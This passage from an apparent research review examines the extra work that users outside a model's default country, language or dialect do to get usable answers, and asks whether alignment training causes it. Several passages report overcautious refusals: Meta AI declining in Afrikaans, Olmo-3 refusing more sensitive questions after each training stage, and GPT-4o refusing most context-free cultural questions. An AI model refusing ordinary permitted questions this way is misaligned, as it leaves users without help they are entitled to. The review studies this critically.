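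*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models with survey answers from across Europe, finds that Claude Opus 4.7 and a Mistral model tend to favor moderate answers. These models may therefore seem to represent some groups well simply because those groups also give moderate answers.

The map's two axes also capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions, so two people at the same point can still disagree about a lot.

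The measure works worst for people who disagree with the majority in their country. Its questions include whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable and how important God is. Cultural prompting moved GPT-4o's answers almost all the way to Jordan's average, which is one of its best results on this measure. But a gay or secular Jordanian might well have preferred the answers they got before naming their country.

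Stating the country is still useful. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, the models matched average views best for Sweden and worst for Bulgaria, and the gap between the two countries was larger than the gap within any single social or demographic factor. But this compares group averages, and people within each country also differ.

Both Tao and colleagues and Eren and colleagues warn that survey answers may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary use. *The Culture Within* uses scenarios closer to what people ask, but it still counts one norm per country as correct, although customs vary by region and generation. Tenzer and colleagues came closest to measuring fit directly by asking Japanese readers what they thought of the emails, though the readers had to imagine being the supervisor. A better test would have people ask their own questions, with and without stating their background,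 and rate the answers without knowing which version of the question each one answered.

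## Studies of the work users do to be understood

The experiments on cultural prompting count the words a researcher adds, but not how long users take to realise those words are needed, how often they fix an answer by hand, or how many give up. Researchers have to study users to measure these things. They also have to study users who fit the model's default doing the same tasks to show that the work is unequal, and few have.

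### A writing experiment in India and the United States

The best evidence comes from Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each had lived in one country since birth. Each wrote four short texts in English: pieces on their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

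A random 65 of the 118 writers got suggestions from GPT-4o while they typed. Up to ten grey words appeared after the cursor, and the writer could press Tab to accept them or keep typing. The other 53 wrote without help.

GPT-4o was given the topic but not the writer's country. The first food it suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. No Indian participant wrote about the first public figure it suggested. The suggestions became more Indian once the text mentioned something Indian, so the writers supplied their context by typing it.

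| | Indian participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Time per text, no suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Time per text, with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Time saved | 35% | 30% |
| Suggestions accepted, average per text | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text that came from suggestions | 53% | 42% |
| Texts in which the writer changed or deleted an accepted suggestion | 63.5% | 59.4% |

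Indians saved slightly more time with the tool than Americans did, but the difference was not statistically significant. The times therefore don't support Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that Americans gained more. A moderate disadvantage for Indians is still possible, because the margin of error runs from Indians saving 85 seconds more per text than Americans to Indians saving 30 seconds less.

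The study's conclusion rests on a different measure, writing speed divided by the number of suggestions accepted. If two people both write 0.4 words a second, but one accepts four suggestions and the other accepts five, the first scores 0.10 and the second 0.08. The measure also doesn't subtract the speed at which people write without help. Indians scored lower on it, but they accepted more suggestions, which by itself lowers the score.

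The evidence that Indians had to do more editing is also weak. The gap between 63.5% and 59.4% looks highly significant in the paper because the team treated 100 random resamples of the texts as new observations in the test. Drawing enough resamples would make any gap look significant. With 144 Indian texts and 116 American ones, the four-point gap has a standard error of about six points. Indians also accepted more suggestions, so they had more to edit.

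The suggestions did change the writing. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from a text whether its author was Indian or American. It was right 90.6% of the time for texts written without suggestions and 83.5% for texts written with them. For the leave emails, which mention no food or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always answering "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time.

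With assistance, the Indian and American texts became more alike. The Indian texts moved toward unaided American writing about twice as far as the American texts moved toward unaided Indian writing. This may be partly because more of the Indian texts came from GPT-4o. The team accepts that heavier use could explain the shift but considers the heavier use part of the problem.

Indians writing about Diwali gave less specific detail when they had suggestions. Those without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while those with them tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which would fit many other festivals. There is less evidence that suggestions changed people's choices. Three Indian texts written with suggestions named sushi as a favourite food, and none written without them did. Christmas was chosen by 3 of 24 writers without suggestions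 and 5 of 36 with them, which is nearly the same share.

The Indian participants didn't measurably lose time, but they may have accepted text that fitted them less well. Someone who measures only effort would miss this, because accepting a bland sentence about Diwali takes less work than replacing it.

Random assignment makes the effect of the suggestions credible within each country, but it can't explain why the countries differ, because nationality wasn't randomly assigned. English was not the first language of most of the Indian participants, and people writing in a second language may like suggestions more regardless of their culture. The test also used inline suggestions, so writers couldn't state their country or ask for something different, as chatbot users can.

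### What users in Kenya and Nigeria reported

In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users, 282 in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria. They use "alignment debt" to mean the work that falls on users when a system doesn't fit their language, culture, internet connection or need for reliable information. The term doesn't refer to alignment training.

Respondents ticked any number of "challenges and/or concerns" on a list, which the team sorted into four groups:

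| Type of problem | Share of the 385 people scored | Items on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural or linguistic | 51.9% | Misunderstands my accent or language; lacks cultural awareness; is biased; feels judgmental or rude |
| Infrastructural | 43.1% | Needs a stronger internet signal; takes too long to load |
| Epistemic | 33.8% | Gives wrong answers; shares misinformation; doesn't show sources or reasoning |
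| Interaction | 14.0% | I struggle with prompting or being understood |

The first row combines different complaints. About 29% of all 411 respondents said that AI tools misunderstand their accent or language, and 21% said that the tools lack cultural awareness. Accents matter only in speech, so some of the 29% must have been referring to voice features.

Oyemike and colleagues report that all 385 people they scored had at least one of these problems. Their method guaranteed this result, because they left out 26 respondents who had ticked only a privacy concern or only "other". Leaving them out has little effect on the main figures. If none of the 26 had a cultural or linguistic problem, including them would lower the share of people with such a problem from 51.9% to 48.7%.

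The survey's lack of default users matters much more. Wrong answers, missing sources and slow loading annoy Americans too, and some Americans would surely also tick "is biased". If 20% of Americans ticked a cultural or linguistic item, the share among Kenyans and Nigerians would be about 32 percentage points higher, but if 45% did, it would be only about seven points higher. The survey can't distinguish these cases, so it shows how many people have a problem but not how much of the problem comes from being outside the default.

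The team recruited a convenience sample through social media advertisements and university and professional networks. Over 95% of respondents were under 35, about 85% had at least some higher education, and 79% used AI every day. The team argues that older and less educated people probably have more trouble, which seems likely, especially if they also have poor connections or little English.

 On the other hand, people with complaints may be keener to fill in a long questionnaire about AI, which would push the figures up.

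The 14.0% figure may understate how many users struggle with prompting, because someone who adds "in Kenya" to every question may regard that as simply how chatbots work and not tick the box. A tick also doesn't indicate whether a problem takes a minute a month or an hour a day.

Checking answers is also work, and 84.6% of respondents said they did it, mostly with Google. The share was 91.5% among those with an epistemic complaint and 80.8% among the others. Distrust may lead people to check, or people who check may find more errors. People with connection problems were slightly less likely to check than others (80.7% against 87.2%). That gap could be chance, or it could arise because checking needs the same poor connection. Respondents with more types of problem tended to consult more sources, but the correlation is weak (0.147), and the highest average, 3.5 sources, comes from six people.

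### Teachers who edit and teachers who give up

For *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands*, Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 school teachers, ten each from South Africa, Taiwan and the United States, for an hour or more each. They sorted the teachers' accounts by how much work a task took and whether it produced anything usable. The table gives the number of teachers, out of ten per country, who described each situation.

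| Situation | Work and result | South Africa | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to parents and pupils | Small edits, usable | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Planning engaging activities | Small edits, usable | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Writing test questions | Much prompting or editing, usable | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Planning activities around local culture | Much prompting or editing, usable | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Using a language or tradition the model barely knows | Nothing usable | 7 | 1 | 0 |
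| Running into a product's or school's restrictions | Nothing usable | 0 | 1 | 1 |

American teachers had to rework test questions about as often as the other teachers Xiao and colleagues interviewed. One found ChatGPT's questions too easy for high school, while another got algebra questions for eight-year-olds. Both problems arose because ChatGPT lacked information about the class, and they have little to do with the country. If the study had included only South Africans, readers could easily have blamed all of this editing on American defaults.

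The countries differ most when a language is unsupported. A South African who teaches English and Sepedi tried ChatGPT in Sepedi and got sentences that made no sense, some of them in Sesotho, a related language. He went back to English. Another teacher watched Meta AI start an answer in Afrikaans, delete it and replace it with a message that it couldn't help. In Taiwan, a kindergarten teacher wanted to explain the difference between two Indigenous dishes of marinated raw meat. ChatGPT couldn't explain it, and there was almost nothing about the dishes online, so she relied on the village elders.

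These cases show why the burden is hard to measure in minutes. Teachers sometimes tried a few more times after a bad answer from ChatGPT, but stopped at once when Meta AI refused. The refusal wasted less of their time but still left them without a lesson in their pupils' language. A teacher who already knows that Sepedi doesn't work spends no time trying. Recorded effort can therefore be lowest where the tool is least useful, unless researchers also count the tasks people gave up or never started.

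The numbers in the table are too small to estimate how common each situation is, and the team didn't intend them for that. The team sought frequent users interested in the cultural side of AI, and nobody timed their work. Interviews like these are better for finding kinds of work that a questionnaire would not have listed.

### Undoing the correction

People who live in the country a model treats as the default and write its main language can still have to do extra work. For *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues interviewed 13 Black Americans about writing tools and watched them use two. Each participant spent three minutes in Google Docs writing gossip as if texting a best friend. A researcher then asked ChatGPT to continue the story in the same style.

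Many participants text in African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. They described restoring words that autocorrect had changed. One expected it to turn "fleek", slang for perfect, into "flake". People make these repairs before sending, so the finished message contains no sign of them. One participant avoided using AI for anything connected with her race.

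Making the tools imitate the dialect wouldn't please everyone. One participant gave ChatGPT's continuation "A for effort", while another compared it to the dialogue in films from the 1970s and found it almost disrespectful. Others wanted the tools to converse in the dialect. Tools that understood the dialect would save users work, but if they also replied in it unasked, users could have a new reason to correct them. Many participants also valued these tools for making their writing look more professional, so the tools saved some work at the office even though they added work in private messages.

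The lead researcher recruited partly through personal social media accounts and group chats, and the team observed no users of other races. The study explains why having to correct autocorrect can feel hurtful as well as inconvenient, but not how much more often Black users have to do it than other users. Much of the evidence is about phone keyboards rather than chatbots.

### Repeating yourself to a voice assistant

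The numbers are larger for speech recognition, the software that turns speech into text for assistants such as Siri and Alexa. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented US dialects at four sites. The Atlanta group was mostly Black, the Gulf Coast group included speakers of French Creole, the Miami Beach group was largely Caribbean and Hispanic, and the Tucson group was mostly Native American. The table shows the percentage who said they respond in each way when the technology fails to understand them.

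| Response | Atlanta (86 people) | Gulf Coast (61) | Miami Beach (43) | Tucson (25) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat themselves | 87.2 | 75.4 | 83.7 | 84.0 | 82.8 |
| Speak more slowly | not asked | 68.9 | 72.1 | 76.0 | 71.3 |
| Ask someone else to operate it | 10.5 | 21.3 | 37.2 | 36.0 | 21.9 |
| Stop using the technology | 47.7 | 36.1 | 55.8 | 80.0 | 49.8 |

Liang and Wassink read the last row as people abandoning speech recognition altogether. Yet everyone in the sample said they regularly used voice technology, so some probably meant they had dropped one product or given up on one request. The Tucson figure is 20 out of 25 people, who weren't randomly sampled. Even with a random sample of that size, the margin of error would run from about 61% to 91%.

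Without a comparison group, the 82.8% figure is weak evidence of inequality, since most people have had to repeat themselves to a phone. Studies that Liang and Wassink cite give better evidence that these systems work less well for some dialects. They measured higher error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers on the main commercial systems. In Liang and Wassink's own survey, one participant described putting on a "white voice" for Siri, and another felt inadequate speaking their own first language. About 63% said they would pay for a service that understood them better, though people often pay less than they say they would.

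None of these percentages applies to typed chatbots. A speech recogniser fails when it mistakes one sound for another, which the speaker can sometimes fix by repeating the words more slowly. A chatbot that assumes the wrong country has usually read every word correctly, so retyping the same question would not help. When someone speaks to a chatbot, the software may mishear the question and the model may then answer it for the wrong country.

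### What the logs could show

There seems to be no study of chat logs that compares how many turns users take, or how often they rephrase or give up, between languages or countries while keeping the task the same. Chat logs seem well suited to studying unequal effort because they record what people typed and cover far more people than any survey.

Researchers could use public collections of chatbot conversations to study the work users do to be understood, but they have mostly used such data for other questions. *WildChat* (2024) contains about a million conversations with ChatGPT, with an average of 2.52 rounds of question and answer, and has more than 100 prompts in each of 68 languages. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations in 95 languages from links that users had made public, and used them to compare chatbots with one another. *Linguistic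 Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) compares what speakers of different languages use ChatGPT for, not how hard they have to work. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) looks for failures in *WildChat*, but only in the English conversations.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Its data include the language of each conversation and some facts about each user, which a study of unequal effort would need, but no American baseline. The companies that run chatbots have far more data than any of these researchers and could make the comparison privately.

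One small study, *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026), gives figures by language. Users asked a relevant follow-up question in 14 of 40 English shopping conversations (35.0%) and in 4 of 27 conversations in other languages (14.8%). According to the paper, these are not effects of language, because the topics, dates and chatbot versions differ. With so few conversations, the gap could also be chance. Even a real gap would not show whether the other users were satisfied sooner or gave up sooner.

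Even in a much larger dataset, conversation length alone would not show whether the model had misunderstood users or their tasks had taken more turns. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), where users also recorded how their conversations had turned out, conversations with follow-ups failed 2.5 times as often as those with a single question. Long conversations are therefore often a sign of trouble, but their length also depends on the task. Coding conversations averaged 5.32 turns and writing conversations 5.88, more than twice the average in *WildChat*. If Polish users ask for more help with code than Spanish users do, their conversations may be longer even though the model understands both equally well.

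Rephrasing is hard to interpret because it doesn't always mean that a request failed. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) describes the logs of an AI design assistant. Users changed their request 44.4% of the time when they typed into its chat, and 33.1% of the time when they searched a gallery of designs. But the chat users were mostly asking for adjustments to a result they already had, such as making it bluer, rather than repeating a failed request.

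The same logs overstated abandonment. They appeared to show 59.5% of chat sessions ending without success, but some of those users had exported their design from another screen, which the software counted as a new session. Failed conversations can also look successful. *MonitrLLM* includes one that looked productive and got a good rating, and only the user's own note revealed that it had failed. Another user stopped after a long coding session because more troubleshooting felt like too much work, which looks the same in a transcript as finishing.

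Comparing languages is also difficult because people may express dissatisfaction differently. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could recognise dissatisfaction from a user's next message, using ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. In English, the best methods scored about 33% on a measure where random guessing would score 17.8%, so even there most of the signal is missing or hard to detect.

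Comparing each message with the user's previous one helped some of the methods in English but gave no clear benefit in Polish, Spanish or Japanese. Counting repeated requests would not distinguish between two of the users. One, writing in Polish, was dissatisfied and sent almost exactly the same request twice. The other, writing in Japanese, told ChatGPT that it had the wrong television programme and described the right one again, but didn't mark the answer as dissatisfying.

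Saito and colleagues have only 20 conversations in Polish, 26 in Japanese and six in Spanish outside their English sample, so they can't separate differences between languages from differences between individuals. The Japanese users marked more answers as dissatisfying than the English users did, but the team collected the Japanese conversations separately, so the difference isn't evidence that ChatGPT served Japanese users worse.

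## Whether alignment training causes the burden

A company that wants its users to spend less effort explaining their context needs to know which stage of training created the model's default. It could be pretraining, because some countries produce far more of the training text than others. It could also be alignment training, in which developers often combine many people's preferences into a single score. If most of those people prefer one answer, the model may learn to give it to everyone, and users who want a different answer have to ask for it.

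The strong version of this claim is that alignment training moves effort from the majority to minorities. A pretrained model is awkward for everyone because it continues text instead of answering questions. Alignment can therefore make a model easier for all its users and still widen the gap in effort between them, which is what the claim is about.

### An illustration with a hundred users

Suppose 100 users send the same short question. Ninety want answer A, ten want answer B, and nothing in the question shows who wants which. The same 100 people rate answers during training. (All of this is invented, to show how the mechanism would work.)

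The developer fits one reward *r* to all the ratings, usually with the formula

share of raters who prefer A = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

For a share of 90%, the reward for A has to be higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. Training then pushes the model towards the higher reward while holding it near its starting behaviour:

odds of A after training = odds of A before × e<sup>(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)/*β*</sup>,

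where *β* sets how firmly it is held. If people like the ninety wrote 90% of the pretraining text, the model might start at odds of 9 to 1. With *β* = 1, the odds become 81 to 1. With *β* = 0.1, they become about 31 billion to 1, so the model practically always answers A.

Let *c* be the number of words a user writes to correct a wrong answer, and *q* the number they write to answer a clarifying question.

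| What the model does | Effort of the ninety | Effort of the ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives A 90% of the time | 9*c* | 9*c* | 18*c* |
| Always gives A | 0 | 10*c* | 10*c* |
| Always gives B | 90*c* | 0 | 90*c* |
| Asks everyone | 90*q* | 10*q* | 100*q* |

If the model doesn't ask which answer a user wants, always giving A takes the least total effort, and the ten users who don't want A do all of it. But training moved little of that effort to them from the majority. If correcting a wrong answer takes *c* words, the ninety write 9*c* fewer words in total than they did before training. The ten write only *c* more in total, because they were already getting the wrong answer nine times out of ten.

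Asking all 100 users which country they mean takes less total effort than defaulting to A only when the effort of answering, *q*, is less than a tenth of the effort of naming a country in the prompt, *c*. If answering takes one word and naming a country takes six, users write 100 extra words in total when the model asks and 60 when it defaults to A. But asking reduces the effort for each of the ten users outside the default from six words to one.

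The case for the majority's answer also assumes that the raters resemble the users. If 90% of raters prefer A but 60% of users want B, always giving A costs 60*c*, compared with 40*c* for always giving B. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, note that the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia.

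### The same models before and after

Ryan and colleagues compared open models built on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B before, during and after alignment training. These models are now very old, but the study covers an unusual range of tests.

In one of them, a model read the transcript of a word-guessing game and had to name the secret word. The players spoke American, Nigerian or Indian English. Before alignment, the models were right only 5% to 8% of the time, with little difference between the groups. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, raised Mistral's accuracy by these percentage points:

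| Fine-tuned version | American | Nigerian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 29.3 | 20.3 | 15.2 |
| OpenChat | 36.3 | 27.9 | 20.3 |

Across the models, alignment training widened the gap between dialects from about one point to as much as 17.1 points, though the models also improved a lot for Indian and Nigerian speakers. The nearly equal scores before training are weak evidence of equal treatment, because a model that is almost always wrong can't score much higher on one dialect than another.

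Preference training, which came next, changed these scores much less. This counts against the pooled-preference explanation, as does the fact that GPT-4, not people, rated the answers for three of the four chat models. The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, learned from human ratings, but Meta never released the version between its two stages of alignment, so outsiders can't separate their effects.

Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers with surveys from seven countries. Llama 2 matched Nigerian answers better than American ones by 2.5 percentage points before alignment, but matched American answers better by 3.5 points afterwards. It matched American answers better than Jordanian ones by 0.3 points before alignment and 4.5 points after, while agreement with German and Australian answers hardly changed relative to American ones. These shifts are consistent across the models but small.

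Alignment often helped speakers of other languages. Scores on a reading test rose in most of the nine languages tested and never fell significantly. One model, Tülu 2, probably benefited because 13.1% of its training examples were in other languages, although its developers had meant to use English ones. Zephyr's examples were 99.9% English, and its scores on a second test fell in six of the nine languages.

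In a newer study, *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) followed Olmo-3-7B, an open model with four released versions, through every stage of training. They asked it 4,442 questions with many valid answers, such as naming a random popular butterfly, 30 times each. If one answer made up more than 65% of the replies, they called it a bias. They then put each question into 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a bias "deep" if the answer's share of direct replies times its share of scenario replies exceeded 0.40, and "shallow" otherwise.

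| Version of Olmo-3-7B | Deep | Shallow | Questions with a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 9.8% | 8.0% | 17.8% |
| After example answers | 10.8% | 25.0% | 35.8% |
| After all alignment stages | 12.6% | 38.9% | 51.5% |

This looks a lot like the step in the illustration from usually giving A to always giving it. Training on example answers added 18 percentage points to the total, preference training about ten, and a last stage of reinforcement learning about five. Nearly all the new biases were shallow. That is fairly good news for users, because a default that disappears when the question is reworded may also disappear when someone names their country. But these questions were about butterflies and numbers, and defaults about customs could behave differently.

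*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), which uses models to predict human judgements, found a similar narrowing. Post-training sharply reduced the variance of the predictions and raised Gemma 3 12B's average bias from 0.009 to 0.098.

Alignment can push a model towards a country other than the United States. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave seven pairs of pretrained and chat models short accounts of disputes between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven pretrained models were close to neutral. After pretraining, all three Western families moved away from China, and three of the four Chinese families moved towards it. The chat version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favored China at odds of about 18 to 1.

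With only seven families, that pattern could be chance (p = 0.125). Bladon and Bent also accept that the pretrained models might have preferences that a forced choice between A and B doesn't reveal, and Mistral's pretrained model rarely chose either letter. Their result is good evidence that post-training can give a model a national preference, but taking China's side in a border dispute is very different from assuming that a user pays Chinese taxes.

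Instruction tuning also shifts models in different directions on cultural norms. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), it made Llama and Qwen more willing to put a person's preference above local custom, but made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the custom.

Alignment can also create work by making a model refuse, because the user then has to rephrase the question or look elsewhere. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, asked models about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. On 29 sensitive questions, about topics such as gender equality and religious tolerance, Olmo-3-32B refused 9.3% of the time after training on examples, 18.6% after preference training and 35.7% after reinforcement learning. The answers it did give were no less accurate at the end of training. But the study has no American baseline, and Americans who ask about the same topics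 may well get refusals too.

### What pretraining had already settled

Câmara takes the opposite view, that a model's cultural defaults come from its pretraining text and that later training mostly changes style and format. Câmara bases this view on earlier papers and does not test it, but some of the evidence supports it.

Ryan and colleagues used 554 Reddit questions about countries, such as which has the best flag, to test the reward model used to train Starling, one of the chat models in their study. On average, the reward model ranked the United States above 99.4% of other countries. Its ranking of the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll had a 0.93 correlation with Americans' ranking. Yet Starling itself ranked countries much as its pretrained model had, not as the reward model did. Preference training apparently has little effect on questions unlike those it contains. If few training questions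 are about tenancy law or phone contracts, the model probably keeps its pretrained default for both.

The places that web text covers also fit the defaults that researchers find in models. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label a large sample of web text. Among Spanish-language texts with cultural content and an identifiable place, 32% were about Spain and 13% about Mexico, though Mexico has far more people. Mor-Lan and colleagues found the same tilt towards Spain in models' answers. Among the English texts, the United States was the most common place at 18%, followed by India at 8%.

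The same audit suggests that alignment training could contribute to the burden because its data contains less cultural content. About 65% of the pretraining sample had cultural content, compared with 12% of a set of example answers, 18% of a preference dataset and 0.8% of a reasoning dataset. The comparison probably exaggerates the drop, because the team labelled whole documents from pretraining but only the prompts from later stages, and a document has more room to mention a country. The team also gave smaller languages a much larger share of the pretraining sample than those languages have online.

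Still, a model can fail to use a local fact it has learned. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. On questions that offered an American city and a local one, Gemma 2 9B chose the local city 43% of the time without context and 100% of the time when the prompt named the country.

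Adding one fixed set of numbers to Gemma's internal state raised the 43% to as much as 80% without a longer prompt. So at least part of the default comes from how the model uses information it already has, which later training could change. When the prompt gave no cultural context, GPT-4o refused to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names, though it refused somewhat less often in languages other than English. Veselovsky and colleagues suspect that a safeguard against cultural bias causes these refusals. If they are right, alignment training has created a need for extra context that affects English speakers as well.

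A Chinese company did all the training of DeepSeek's models. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, gave DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 Hofstede's questionnaire in English and Chinese, each time naming the United States, China or no country. Both models scored closer to the United States than to China in all six conditions. GPT-4, an American model, scored closer to China when asked in English with no country named.

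The developer's nationality therefore doesn't determine the default, but this result doesn't show which training stage does. A Chinese company may pretrain on a lot of English web text and may also train on example answers from American models. Prompting can still shift the models' answers. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown report that naming China cut DeepSeek-V3's distance from the Chinese scores from 314 to 189.

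The surveys may be part of the problem. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) placed models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, and all ten that gave usable positions fell in its self-expression half, whether their developers were American, European or Chinese. AceGPT-7B, which had extra training on Arabic text, gave no usable position, and even a generous reading of its answers didn't place it closer to Arab values. The paper attributes much of the Western result to the test, which reduces ten English questions to two axes. DeepSeek's result comes from a different questionnaire but deserves similar caution.

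A cleaner experiment would train each of two pretrained models on each of two sets of instruction data and see whether the default follows the model or the data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tried to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning on cognitive biases, using the open models OLMo-7B and T5-11B. There seems to be no such experiment on which country a model assumes.

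### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, acknowledges that its defaults "will not work for all users and contexts". Users and developers can override them, but users then bear the burden of the added context.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes versions of ChatGPT adapted to particular countries, including a pilot for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. Adaptation may change the language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts". This restriction presumably applies to disputed facts and still allows ChatGPT to give a British user the British tax deadline. The page gives no rule for which country ChatGPT should assume when the user hasn't named one.

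In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic hopes that people from many ethical traditions would recognise Claude as "nuanced, sensible, open-minded, and culturally savvy" (quoted by thezvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). The passage is about ethical judgement, so a model could fit that description and still default to American employment law when answering a New Zealander.

### Training that keeps groups apart

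In the hundred-user illustration, the developer could fit one reward to the ninety users and another to the ten. Everyone would then get the answer they prefer, provided the model knew which group they belonged to. Users would still have to say which group they are in, unless the product had stored it or the model could infer it.

Most methods with published results train models on data from particular countries or cultures, and the gains have been modest. In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025), training Qwen2.5 7B this way did not improve its results on survey questions in English. In the local languages, the trained model predicted individuals' answers 1.43% more accurately.

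*From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) gives each culture its own adapter, a small set of extra weights. Adding stories about everyday norms to the survey data made the adapters more distinct but lowered the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on a test of general knowledge. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), which trained on survey answers from 14 countries, found a trade-off between matching those answers and keeping the cultures distinct.

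That study trained and tested its models on different questions from the same survey, so a model could do well by learning how the survey works. *PLURAL* (2026) trains Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of answers, one that people in a given country would prefer and one they would reject. Its check is better because it scores the model's open-ended answers on a separate framework of cultural values.

Sahu and colleagues got a larger gain by labelling the training data. They tagged each example with its culture, place, subject, task and language, and put the tags after the prompt and again before the answer. They removed the tags from the prompt in half the examples so that the model would learn to infer them. A model with 3.35 billion parameters trained this way scored 73.4% on a test of social norms, compared with 65.4% after training on the same data without tags. Its mathematics score didn't change,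 and its score on facts about everyday life fell by one point.

Simply training an existing model further on the cultural examples raised its score on the norms test by 0.2 points and lowered its mathematics score by five. The tags covered much more than culture, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped. Tagging is still the most appealing of these methods for users, because a model that writes the tags itself supplies context they would otherwise have to type, though this adds a few output tokens.

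### Separate answers for tokens and context

Alignment training doesn't change the tokenizer, so it can't cause a token premium, but it can raise the premium's absolute cost. Ryan and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback makes answers longer. If this training adds 100 tokens to an English answer, an Odia speaker using GPT-4o's tokenizer pays for about 500 extra tokens, although the ratio between the two bills stays the same.

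Alignment training probably adds to the extra context these users have to give, but less directly than the pooled-preference explanation suggests. The country a model assumes by default seems to depend largely on its pretraining text. Alignment then makes the model fall back on one answer more consistently, and in the studies that separate the training stages, training on example answers had more of this effect than training on preferences. The evidence for both points is indirect, because none of these studies measured how many words a user has to add. A direct test would be to ask all four versions of Olmo-3 the same everyday questions, with and without the user's country, and see at which stage naming the country starts to matter more.

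## How to measure the whole burden

Even that test would cover only the extra words, and the figures researchers already publish are just as incomplete. In Somide's comparison, a language's token count didn't indicate how well GPT-4o performed in it. Indian writers saved time with GPT-4o's suggestions, but the time saved didn't reflect the detail their texts about Diwali lost.

In comparisons like these, both cost and quality can differ between groups. A fairer comparison would hold quality fixed and measure how much each group has to spend to reach it.

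### The price of an equally good answer

Economists do this to estimate the extra cost of living with a disability. A household that spends part of its income on disability-related needs has a lower standard of living than a similar household with the same income. *Estimating the additional costs of living with a disability* gives the model:

standard of living = *α* × income + *β* × disability + other terms,

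where disability is 1 for a household with a disabled member and 0 otherwise. Since *β* is negative, the household needs −*β*/*α* more income to catch up. If £100 a week raises the living-standard score by 0.5 points and disability lowers it by 0.4 (invented figures), the extra cost is £80 a week.

Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, apply a similar idea to mortgages. For each rejected applicant, they calculate the smallest feasible change, such as in income or debt, that would get the loan approved. Rejected women needed larger changes than rejected men, even when the lending model passed standard fairness tests. Those tests measure only the decisions, not how hard a rejection is to reverse. Chatbot users could likewise get equally good answers after very different amounts of work.

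For a chatbot, let *C* be the least that a user in a given group must spend, on average, to get an answer that meets a fixed standard. Then

extra cost = *C*<sub>group</sub> − *C*<sub>default</sub>,

burden ratio = *C*<sub>group</sub> ÷ *C*<sub>default</sub>.

*C* includes the input tokens, the output tokens, and the time spent writing, waiting, reading and checking. The token premium raises both token counts and the waiting time. Extra content adds writing time and input tokens, and an extra turn adds to all of these.

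Measuring only the least a user needs to add can understate the burden. Six words about the user's country take few tokens and little effort, but only if the user knows which six words to include. Researchers can find the shortest successful prompt by trying many, while real users have to guess. A study should therefore also record the tokens and effort that real users spend. The difference between this and the minimum is the extra burden of not knowing what to tell the model.

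### A Marathi speaker and an English speaker

This example is hypothetical except for GPT-4o's list prices and the Marathi premium of 1.82 that Arimbur and colleagues measured on its tokenizer. An American sends a 100-token question in English and gets a usable 300-token answer. A Marathi speaker with the same need has to include 40% more content in each message. The first answer still doesn't meet that need, so they send a second message of the same length.

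| | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost, US cents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English speaker, one turn | 100 | 300 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Same content in Marathi | 182 | 546 | 0.59 | 1.8 |
| With 40% more content | 255 | 546 | 0.61 | 1.9 |
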